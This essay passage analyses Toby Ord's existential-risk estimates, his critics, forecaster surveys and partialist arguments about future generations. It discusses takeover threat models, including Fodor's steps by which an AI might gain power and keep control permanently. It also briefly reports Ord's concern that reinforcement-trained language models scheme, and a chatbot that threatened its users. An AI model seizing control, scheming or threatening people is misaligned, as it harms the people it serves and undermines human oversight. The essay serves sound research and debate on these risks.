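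Ord partly accepts this. He considers a skeptic who puts the risk at 1 in 100 to be fairly close to his own view, because it would not take much evidence to move someone between the two figures. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, though, the evidence would have to be eleven times as likely if the catastrophe were coming as if it were not. That is substantial evidence, although several weaker pieces could add up to it. It is easier to accept Ord's practical point that even a 1 in 100 chance of losing the whole future would be a global priority.

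### Early criticisms

James Fodor, an early critic of the book, complained that Ord never explained how he had reached his figures, so nobody could check them. Fodor divided the risk from AI into four steps. He gave a 50% chance that someone would build AI able to outperform people at essentially everything within a century. He then gave a 10% chance that it would gain the power to take over, a 10% chance that it would have a reason to, and a 10% chance that it would wipe out humanity or keep control permanently:

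0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

That is 1 in 2,000, or 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. Fodor's figure for engineered pandemics was even lower, at 2 in a million.

Fodor doubted that intelligence alone brings power. Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their generation, but they took over existing organizations through political skill and the loyalty of their followers. A machine without a body might find that loyalty hard to win. Fodor also pointed out that Ord's argument mostly concerns systems that maximize a reward, while AI might settle for what is good enough, as people often do. He doubted that an AI's rule would be bad forever, since its goals could change over time, as people's do.

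Ord and Fodor agree on the chance that someone will build such AI. Fodor's other three steps would together match Ord's 1 in 5 if he gave each a probability of about 58% instead of 10%. Fodor's last 10% looks the hardest to defend. An AI with the power and a reason to take over would usually have a reason to stay in power, and a change in its goals would not necessarily return control to people. Raising that figure to 50% brings Fodor's total to 1 in 400, which is still far below Ord's overall estimate but higher than Ord's figure for nuclear war.

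Ben Garfinkel, then Ord's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the risk at between 0.1% and 1%, about ten times lower than he had once thought. AI was the only entry in the table on which he meaningfully disagreed with Ord. He still thought his figure was more than high enough to justify a lot of work.

Ord also leaves unclear what his 1 in 10 covers. He mostly discusses AI that seizes control in pursuit of its own goals. But AI could also cause a catastrophe by making a mistake while trying to follow instructions, or by obeying a dictator. It could make nuclear war more likely without having any goals at all. Ord also mentions deliberate misuse and a "slow slide" in which people gradually hand over power to AI systems, but he does not say whether the 1 in 10 includes either. If it doesn't, the total risk from AI is higher than the table suggests. A permanent dictatorship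 that relied on AI might instead belong with the dystopias in the "other" row.

### How Ord's view changed

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk on how the risks had changed, Ord said that one part of his argument no longer applied directly. When he wrote the book, the leading systems on the way to general AI learned to play games by reinforcement learning and were built to beat an opponent. Language models had since replaced them. These are not inherently agents, although Ord expected people to make powerful agents out of them. They have also learned from about a trillion words of human writing, much of it about how people treat one another. The difficulty is therefore now getting AI to act on human values, rather than giving it enough information about them.

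Ord also thought that progress might slow near the human level, because the models learn from human writing. But he worried about the race between the biggest technology companies. Microsoft had released a chatbot that threatened its users, and Google had merged its two AI laboratories to compete. Ord feared that these companies understood the dangers less well than the laboratories did and would push the laboratories into riskier releases. He found governments' actions more encouraging. In late 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes.

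He called the overall picture for AI mixed. He gave no new figures for any of the risks, because the old ones were rounded and none had changed much. He said the risk from climate change had fallen, since the worst scenarios for emissions and warming now looked less likely, and the risk from nuclear war had risen with the invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He does not appear to have published a new figure for AI risk since then.

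One of the encouraging changes did not last. Metacast's *Toby Ord* (2025), a summary of a November 2025 podcast interview, describes Ord's concern that reinforcement learning has led language models to pursue goals and even to scheme. That makes them more like the systems he described in the book.

In *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He defines it loosely as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon, had a median of 2030 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, yet he gave a 10% chance that it would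 take more than 25 years. Ord wants governments to prepare for an early arrival without neglecting work that takes a decade to produce results. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't.

Ord does not say how this forecast affects his 1 in 10 estimate. If there is only a 10% chance that transformative AI will take more than a century, there is a 90% chance that it will come sooner. In 2020 he gave about a 50% chance to AI that outperforms people at almost everything. If such AI still had a 1 in 5 chance of leading to catastrophe, the total risk would now be 18%. To keep the total at 1 in 10, that chance would have to fall to about 1 in 9. The comparison is rough because the two definitions of advanced AI differ. But unless Ord now thinks advanced AI would be considerably safer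 than he thought in 2020, his old figure is too low by his own reasoning.

### From caution to a moratorium

In *Defending the far future* (December 2020), the philosopher Robert Sparrow accused Ord of lacking the courage of his convictions, because Ord considered AI the greatest danger to humanity but argued only that people should "proceed with caution." Ord thought a ban would fail because a few rogue actors could ignore it. Sparrow replied that rogue actors could also ignore regulations whenever profit or national interest gave them a reason to, and that this was exactly when regulation mattered. Ord's position was mild at the time. In the extract that Nautilus published, he wrote that those who urged caution typically recommended research on alignment rather than government regulation.

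He now goes much further. In a podcast interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded on 2 July, Ord supported a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He prefers this to a pause, after which development would resume automatically. A moratorium would stay in place until society found a compelling case for lifting it. Ord thinks humanity has established neither the safety nor the legitimacy needed to create superintelligence.

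Ord also addresses the problem of rogue actors. He thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the danger will become easier to see as AI improves, and because neither could safely win a race to dominate the other. Each would need to check that the other was keeping its word. Ord recalls that the Americans and Soviets once sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on runways for spy planes to see. The United States and China could similarly destroy equal numbers of AI chips, or restrict the equipment for making them, which only a handful of companies produce. Ord also hopes that people will come to see the most reckless research as wrong, and points out that almost nobody wants to clone humans, even though scientists probably could.

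Sparrow can no longer say that Ord asks only for caution, but he is still right on the harder point that rules are weakest where the incentives to break them are strongest. Cloning a person brings no great military or commercial advantage, whereas building superintelligence might. Ord accepts that a moratorium could backfire if computing power kept accumulating and many companies waited just below the limit, ready to race when the moratorium ended.

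### Other estimates in 2026

In the July interview, Ord was impressed that AI had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but he said it had not shown that it could invent new mathematical theories. He finds founding a new branch of mathematics more impressive than proving a difficult theorem, though he did not claim that AI would never manage it. His remarks do not cover AI results or forecasts from autumn 2026.

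Forecasters disagree about how soon advanced AI will come. In the forecast Ord reproduced in March, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028. Ord himself gave about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2029. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because AI might outperform experts for some time before it transforms the world. Ord told Wiblin that even a superintelligent system might at first be like a brilliant graduate with no work experience, and could need six months to twenty years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats the related gap between well-defined tasks and messy real work as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting.

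A February 2026 survey suggests that many people who work on these dangers are now more worried than Ord was in 2020. It covers 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, who agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

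The question was not limited to AI, so the answers should be compared with Ord's total of 1 in 6. The survey also covered about 74 years instead of 100, which makes the difference larger. But several respondents said that people could lose power permanently without losing everything of value, so some of the 25% may not count as existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Selection is a more serious problem, because people rarely become leaders in this field unless they already think the risk is high. Critics of the survey also noted that even some groups within the field had few representatives at the event.

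The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together a broader group of subject experts and people with strong forecasting records. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, but that difference cannot explain such a wide range.

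The summit survey also asked where the field should direct its effort, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents slightly favored spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because those who expected advanced AI to arrive later wanted to cut back. Many specialists therefore think the most neglected danger is AI that does exactly what its owners want, and it is unclear where that danger belongs in Ord's table.

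## Whether these reasons answer critics who put people now alive first

Critics of *The Precipice* rarely deny that human extinction would be terrible, but they object to the priority Ord gives to preventing it. They think people now alive have a stronger claim on our help than people who may live thousands of years from now. This is a form of what philosophers call partialism, the view that we may, or must, give more weight to people with whom we have special ties, such as family, compatriots or contemporaries. Ord disagrees that contemporaries should get more weight. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that people still to come "don't count any less than we do."

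### Whether nearer generations have a stronger claim

The usual argument for Ord's position is that being born later does not make people less deserving or their needs less pressing. But special relationships can justify unequal concern for people of equal worth, as Mogensen (2019) argues in his talk *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta* (delta is the economists' symbol for pure time preference). He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think strangers have a lower moral status. Perhaps, then, the present generation may favor its children over its grandchildren, and its grandchildren over more distant descendants, as the family tie weakens. Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship."

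Derek Parfit argued that such ties make no difference when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Diverting it may be permissible, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if that one person is your child.

Mogensen accepts another of Parfit's points, which limits the discount. Kinship adds to the concern we owe to any stranger, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. A discount rate of 1.5% a year, which the economist William Nordhaus has used, breaks this rule. It makes a benefit to a living relative worth 1,710 times the same benefit to a descendant 500 years from now. Since the descendant must count for at least as much as a living stranger, we would have to value a benefit to one living relative at least as much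 as the same benefit to each of 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this gives too much weight to clan loyalty.

Kinship also gives nobody a reason to prefer living strangers to future ones. Most people in rich countries are equally unrelated to the poor people abroad who need clean water now and to those whom climate change will harm later. Mogensen suggests that this may change when all of humanity acts together. If two mothers can jointly save two of three drowning boys, their two sons and a stranger, each has a special reason to save only her own son, but together they have most reason to save both sons. In the same way, everyone now alive might together have a special reason to favor the next generation. Mogensen concludes in the published version, *The only ethical argument for positive δ* (2022), that the limits on discounting for kinship largely do not apply to decisions that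 concern the global community as a whole. *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* (2024) also defends a concern for future well-being that declines with time, partly because of special duties.

Mogensen was exploring the idea and did not endorse it. Even if it is right, concern for later people levels off instead of fading to nothing, and a long future contains very many people. Suppose each person alive today counts a thousand times as much as someone in the far future. Eight billion living people would then count for as much as eight trillion future ones. At eight billion new people a century, humanity would reach that total in 100,000 years, a tenth of the lifespan of a typical mammalian species. Partiality towards nearer generations therefore weakens Ord's case from the future, but can defeat it only if humanity's future is fairly short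 or people who never exist lose nothing.

### Whether the far future crowds out the present

Sparrow worries about the many people today who face starvation, disease or civil war and have no time to think about humanity's survival. He thinks Ord's argument could lead people to abandon all their present concerns, although Ord denies this. He also thinks it may distract them from disasters short of extinction. Ord writes that even 20°C of warming would probably not wipe out humanity, but Sparrow finds little comfort in this, given the disasters that 1°C has already brought. Jim Holt similarly complains in The New York Review of Books that Ord's reasoning implies we should worry relatively less about climate change, which is certain to do grave harm, and more about rogue AI, which may never appear.

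The worry is most serious for utilitarians, who hold that we should do whatever produces the most well-being. Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, argues that utilitarianism seems to imply that the duty to improve the long-term future overrides any duty to help people who are badly off now. Philosophers have usually assumed instead that utilitarianism requires the rich to give their money to the very poor.

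Ord answers in part that disasters short of extinction also make extinction more likely. He told Fitch that a century of climate stress and quarrels over who should pay for it would leave countries less able to deal with other threats. He thinks this indirect effect matters more than the direct risk from warming. He also guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. This gives people who care only about the long term a reason to work on climate change and peace. But that reason depends on the work's effect on humanity's survival, so a famine that killed a million people without destabilizing any major country would hardly count. To explain why the famine matters, Ord needs the ordinary duty to help people in need, which he accepts.

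Some evidence suggests that talk of extinction doesn't make people forget present problems. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but they still worried more about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. The experiments measured only concern, though, and it is easier to worry about several problems than to fund them all. The effect of Ord's priorities on other causes depends on how much he wants to spend. In the book he proposes raising spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, and perhaps eventually to 1% of the world's output, which would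 leave 99% for everything else.

### Why humanity's end matters to the living

Holt's deeper complaint is that Ord never fully explains why people today should care whether humanity disappears after they die. Ord appeals to the happiness and achievements of distant generations, but Holt wants a reason that starts from our own lives. He finds one in the work of the philosopher Samuel Scheffler.

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would be dismayed, even though they wouldn't be there, and that much of what they do would come to seem less worthwhile. Cancer research is his main example. A cure may be decades away, and even one found tomorrow would help patients only for a short time. People would also have less reason to pursue political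 reform, put up new buildings or produce much of their art and scholarship, and fewer would want children. Yet people willingly begin such work knowing that they will die before it produces results, so it would seem pointless because everyone else would die too.

Some of the horror in this example comes from the early deaths of people we love. To remove it, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for over 25 years. Nobody has to die young, but people sink into apathy and despair as humanity ages towards extinction. Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture", which refers to other people living on after us, is that people in such a world really would lose confidence in many of their activities and stop seeing reasons to pursue them. He points out that everyone now alive will soon be dead and governments don't treat this as an emergency, yet it would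 be a catastrophe if nobody new were going to be born. He concludes that, in this respect, the existence of strangers who have not yet been born matters more to us than our own survival.

Holt calls this motive partly self-interested, since our lives would lose much of their value without successors. Scheffler himself presents it as evidence that people are less selfish than they think. Either way, it is a partialist reason to care about the future. On this view, later people matter because they can finish our work, continue our traditions and remember us, which an equally happy civilization in another galaxy could not do.

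This reason weakens the further in the future humanity's end lies. In the film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will someday break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Holt concludes that we should sacrifice enough to make humanity likely to survive until our present aims succeed, and leave the rest to later generations. He thinks this avoids the unlimited sacrifices that he believes Ord's model requires.

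A limited sacrifice could still be large. If our projects need three more centuries and the risk stays at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century, humanity has only a 58% chance of lasting that long. To raise the chance to 95%, people would have to cut the risk to about 1.7% per century, roughly a tenth of its present level. After that, Scheffler's reason would justify little further sacrifice.

The conjecture is a guess about human psychology, and a novel cannot confirm it. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that life in both doomed worlds might keep its value and meaning. Holt concedes that friendship, games and sensual pleasure would survive, so people who live mainly for these have less reason to worry. Scheffler's argument also gives us little direct reason to prevent an extinction 500 years away. It gives us an indirect reason, because the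 next generation will need successors as much as we do, and parents who want their children's lives to have a point must also want people to come after their children.

Ord is closer to this view than Holt suggests. In his case from the past, Ord already describes humanity as a partnership whose projects no single generation can finish. Scheffler adds an account of why the living have a stake in that partnership.

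### How far the five reasons agree

Ord's general answer to partialists is that they do not have to accept impartiality over time, because several moral traditions support protecting humanity. The five reasons differ a good deal, however, in what they offer a partialist:

| Reason | To whom the duty is owed | Does it need a vast future? | Does it appeal to partialists? | Does it say how much to give up? |
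|---|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Living people | No | Yes | Yes: as much as their own safety is worth to them |
| People to come | Later generations | Only to outweigh nearly everything else | Weakly, since distant people count only as strangers | Only through a calculation that may set no limit |
| The past | The dead, or the successors who should inherit from us | No | Yes, especially to those loyal to a tradition | Roughly: no more than earlier people gave up |
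| Humanity's character | Humanity itself | No, but it needs a long one | To those who identify with humanity as a whole | No |
| Humanity's place in the universe | Other living things, or nobody in particular | Largely | Very little | No |

Ord is right that people can reject impartiality and still have reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe, and his critics mostly accept this. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on the ethics of existential risk distinguishes whether a moral view regards reducing the risk as good from whether it would put that work first. Reducing existential risk may be harder than other good work, and its defenders often rely on the enormous stakes to make up for this. Someone who considers it about as important as other global problems may therefore do better to work on something else. Anyone who rejects the case based on the future can't appeal to the enormous stakes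 that come with it. Loyalty to the dead is a reason to keep humanity going, but it is not in itself a reason to put this before feeding the hungry.

### What the living would pay for their own safety

Only concern for people now alive comes with an established method for deciding how much to spend. Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI*, writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%, because a thousandth of the world's population is about eight million people. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of its size would save about 800,000. Gowers has not settled on a probability, but partialists will recognize his motive. He asks whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face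 if he believed the risk was high and made no great effort to reduce it.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, use this kind of reasoning to work out a budget for the United States to prevent catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. Ord's estimates for the century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which they combine into a total risk of 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

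They propose a set of measures that includes better protective equipment, vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points:

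0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 American lives saved in expectation

Government agencies put a price on such benefits by asking what people will pay for small gains in safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. At that price, the lowest in the range used by the US Department of Transportation, the 181,500 lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which reduces it to $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. The measures are therefore worth their cost even if foreigners and future generations count for nothing. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

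The weakest number is the reduction of 0.1 points, which is their own judgment. It amounts to removing about a twentieth of the risk they estimate for the decade. The measures would still break even at 0.06 points, or at about 0.08 if only Americans now alive count. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk* (Jones 2025) uses a different economic model and reaches a similar view. In most of its scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk alone is justified without placing any value on future generations. That is as much as Ord's long-term target for all existential risks together.

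Shulman and Thornley think governments should use this argument instead of the case from the future, which they say "overshoots." If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from the world. Voters would not accept this. Ord has replied that counting everyone equally doesn't commit anyone to such sacrifices. People who believe that all races and nations matter equally can still limit what a government may demand, and so can people who believe the same of all generations. His reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but unlike cost-benefit analysis, it doesn't give a government a way to work out how much safety a billion dollars must buy to be well spent.

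The calculation counts only deaths, however, and some existential catastrophes, such as a bloodless AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship, kill few people or none. Living people would pay something to avoid losing their freedom, but the price of a life does not measure how much.

Timing also matters, because a danger late in the century would fall mostly on people not yet born. Suppose the same $400 billion bought the same reduction in risk, but fifty years from now instead of ten. The benefit would be about $43 billion when discounted at 7%, and about $290 billion at 3%, which is still less than the cost. Most of the years of life saved would also belong to people born after today.

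### When the reasons conflict

Present and future people would both gain from better pandemic defenses, but refuges designed to help survivors rebuild civilization would do little for most people now alive. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should spend only as much on these refuges as today's citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future.

Advanced AI could produce a much sharper conflict. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who already exist, as partialists might wish. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured aging, and people then died only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching this AI immediately kills everyone. Compared with never launching it, an immediate launch raises life expectancy if:

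(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If the AI added only twenty years to people's lives, a risk of up to one in three would still be acceptable. Bostrom compares the choice to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If waiting might make AI safer, he finds that the best delay is often a few years at most, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Ord's case from the future favors a longer delay. Several decades would be a small loss compared with making humanity's whole future safer, but many people now alive would die in that time. A long moratorium on superintelligence, which Ord now supports, could therefore be right for humanity but bad for most people now alive.

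In an online discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom described the focus on existing people as one possible part of a more plausible view, not as a complete moral view. A critic there complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The calculation also leaves out Scheffler's observation that living people want more than extra years for themselves. Few grandparents would accept a 97% chance that their whole family dies tomorrow in return for a 3% chance of living for centuries. But people who expected to live for 1,400 years might depend less on successors, because they could finish many of their own projects.

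The two sides also disagree about the size of the danger, which matters more to partialists than to Ord. If the risk from AI is 10% this century and much of it falls in the next twenty years, people now alive have strong reasons to pay for safety. If it is 1 in 1,000, the risk per decade is about 0.01 percentage points. Removing all of a decade's risk would then achieve only a tenth of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley assume, and AI safety would have to cost correspondingly less to be worth it for the living. Someone who accepts the case from the future, and expects humanity to be safe once it has survived this century, could still value removing the century's 1 in 1,000 risk at ten centuries of human life.
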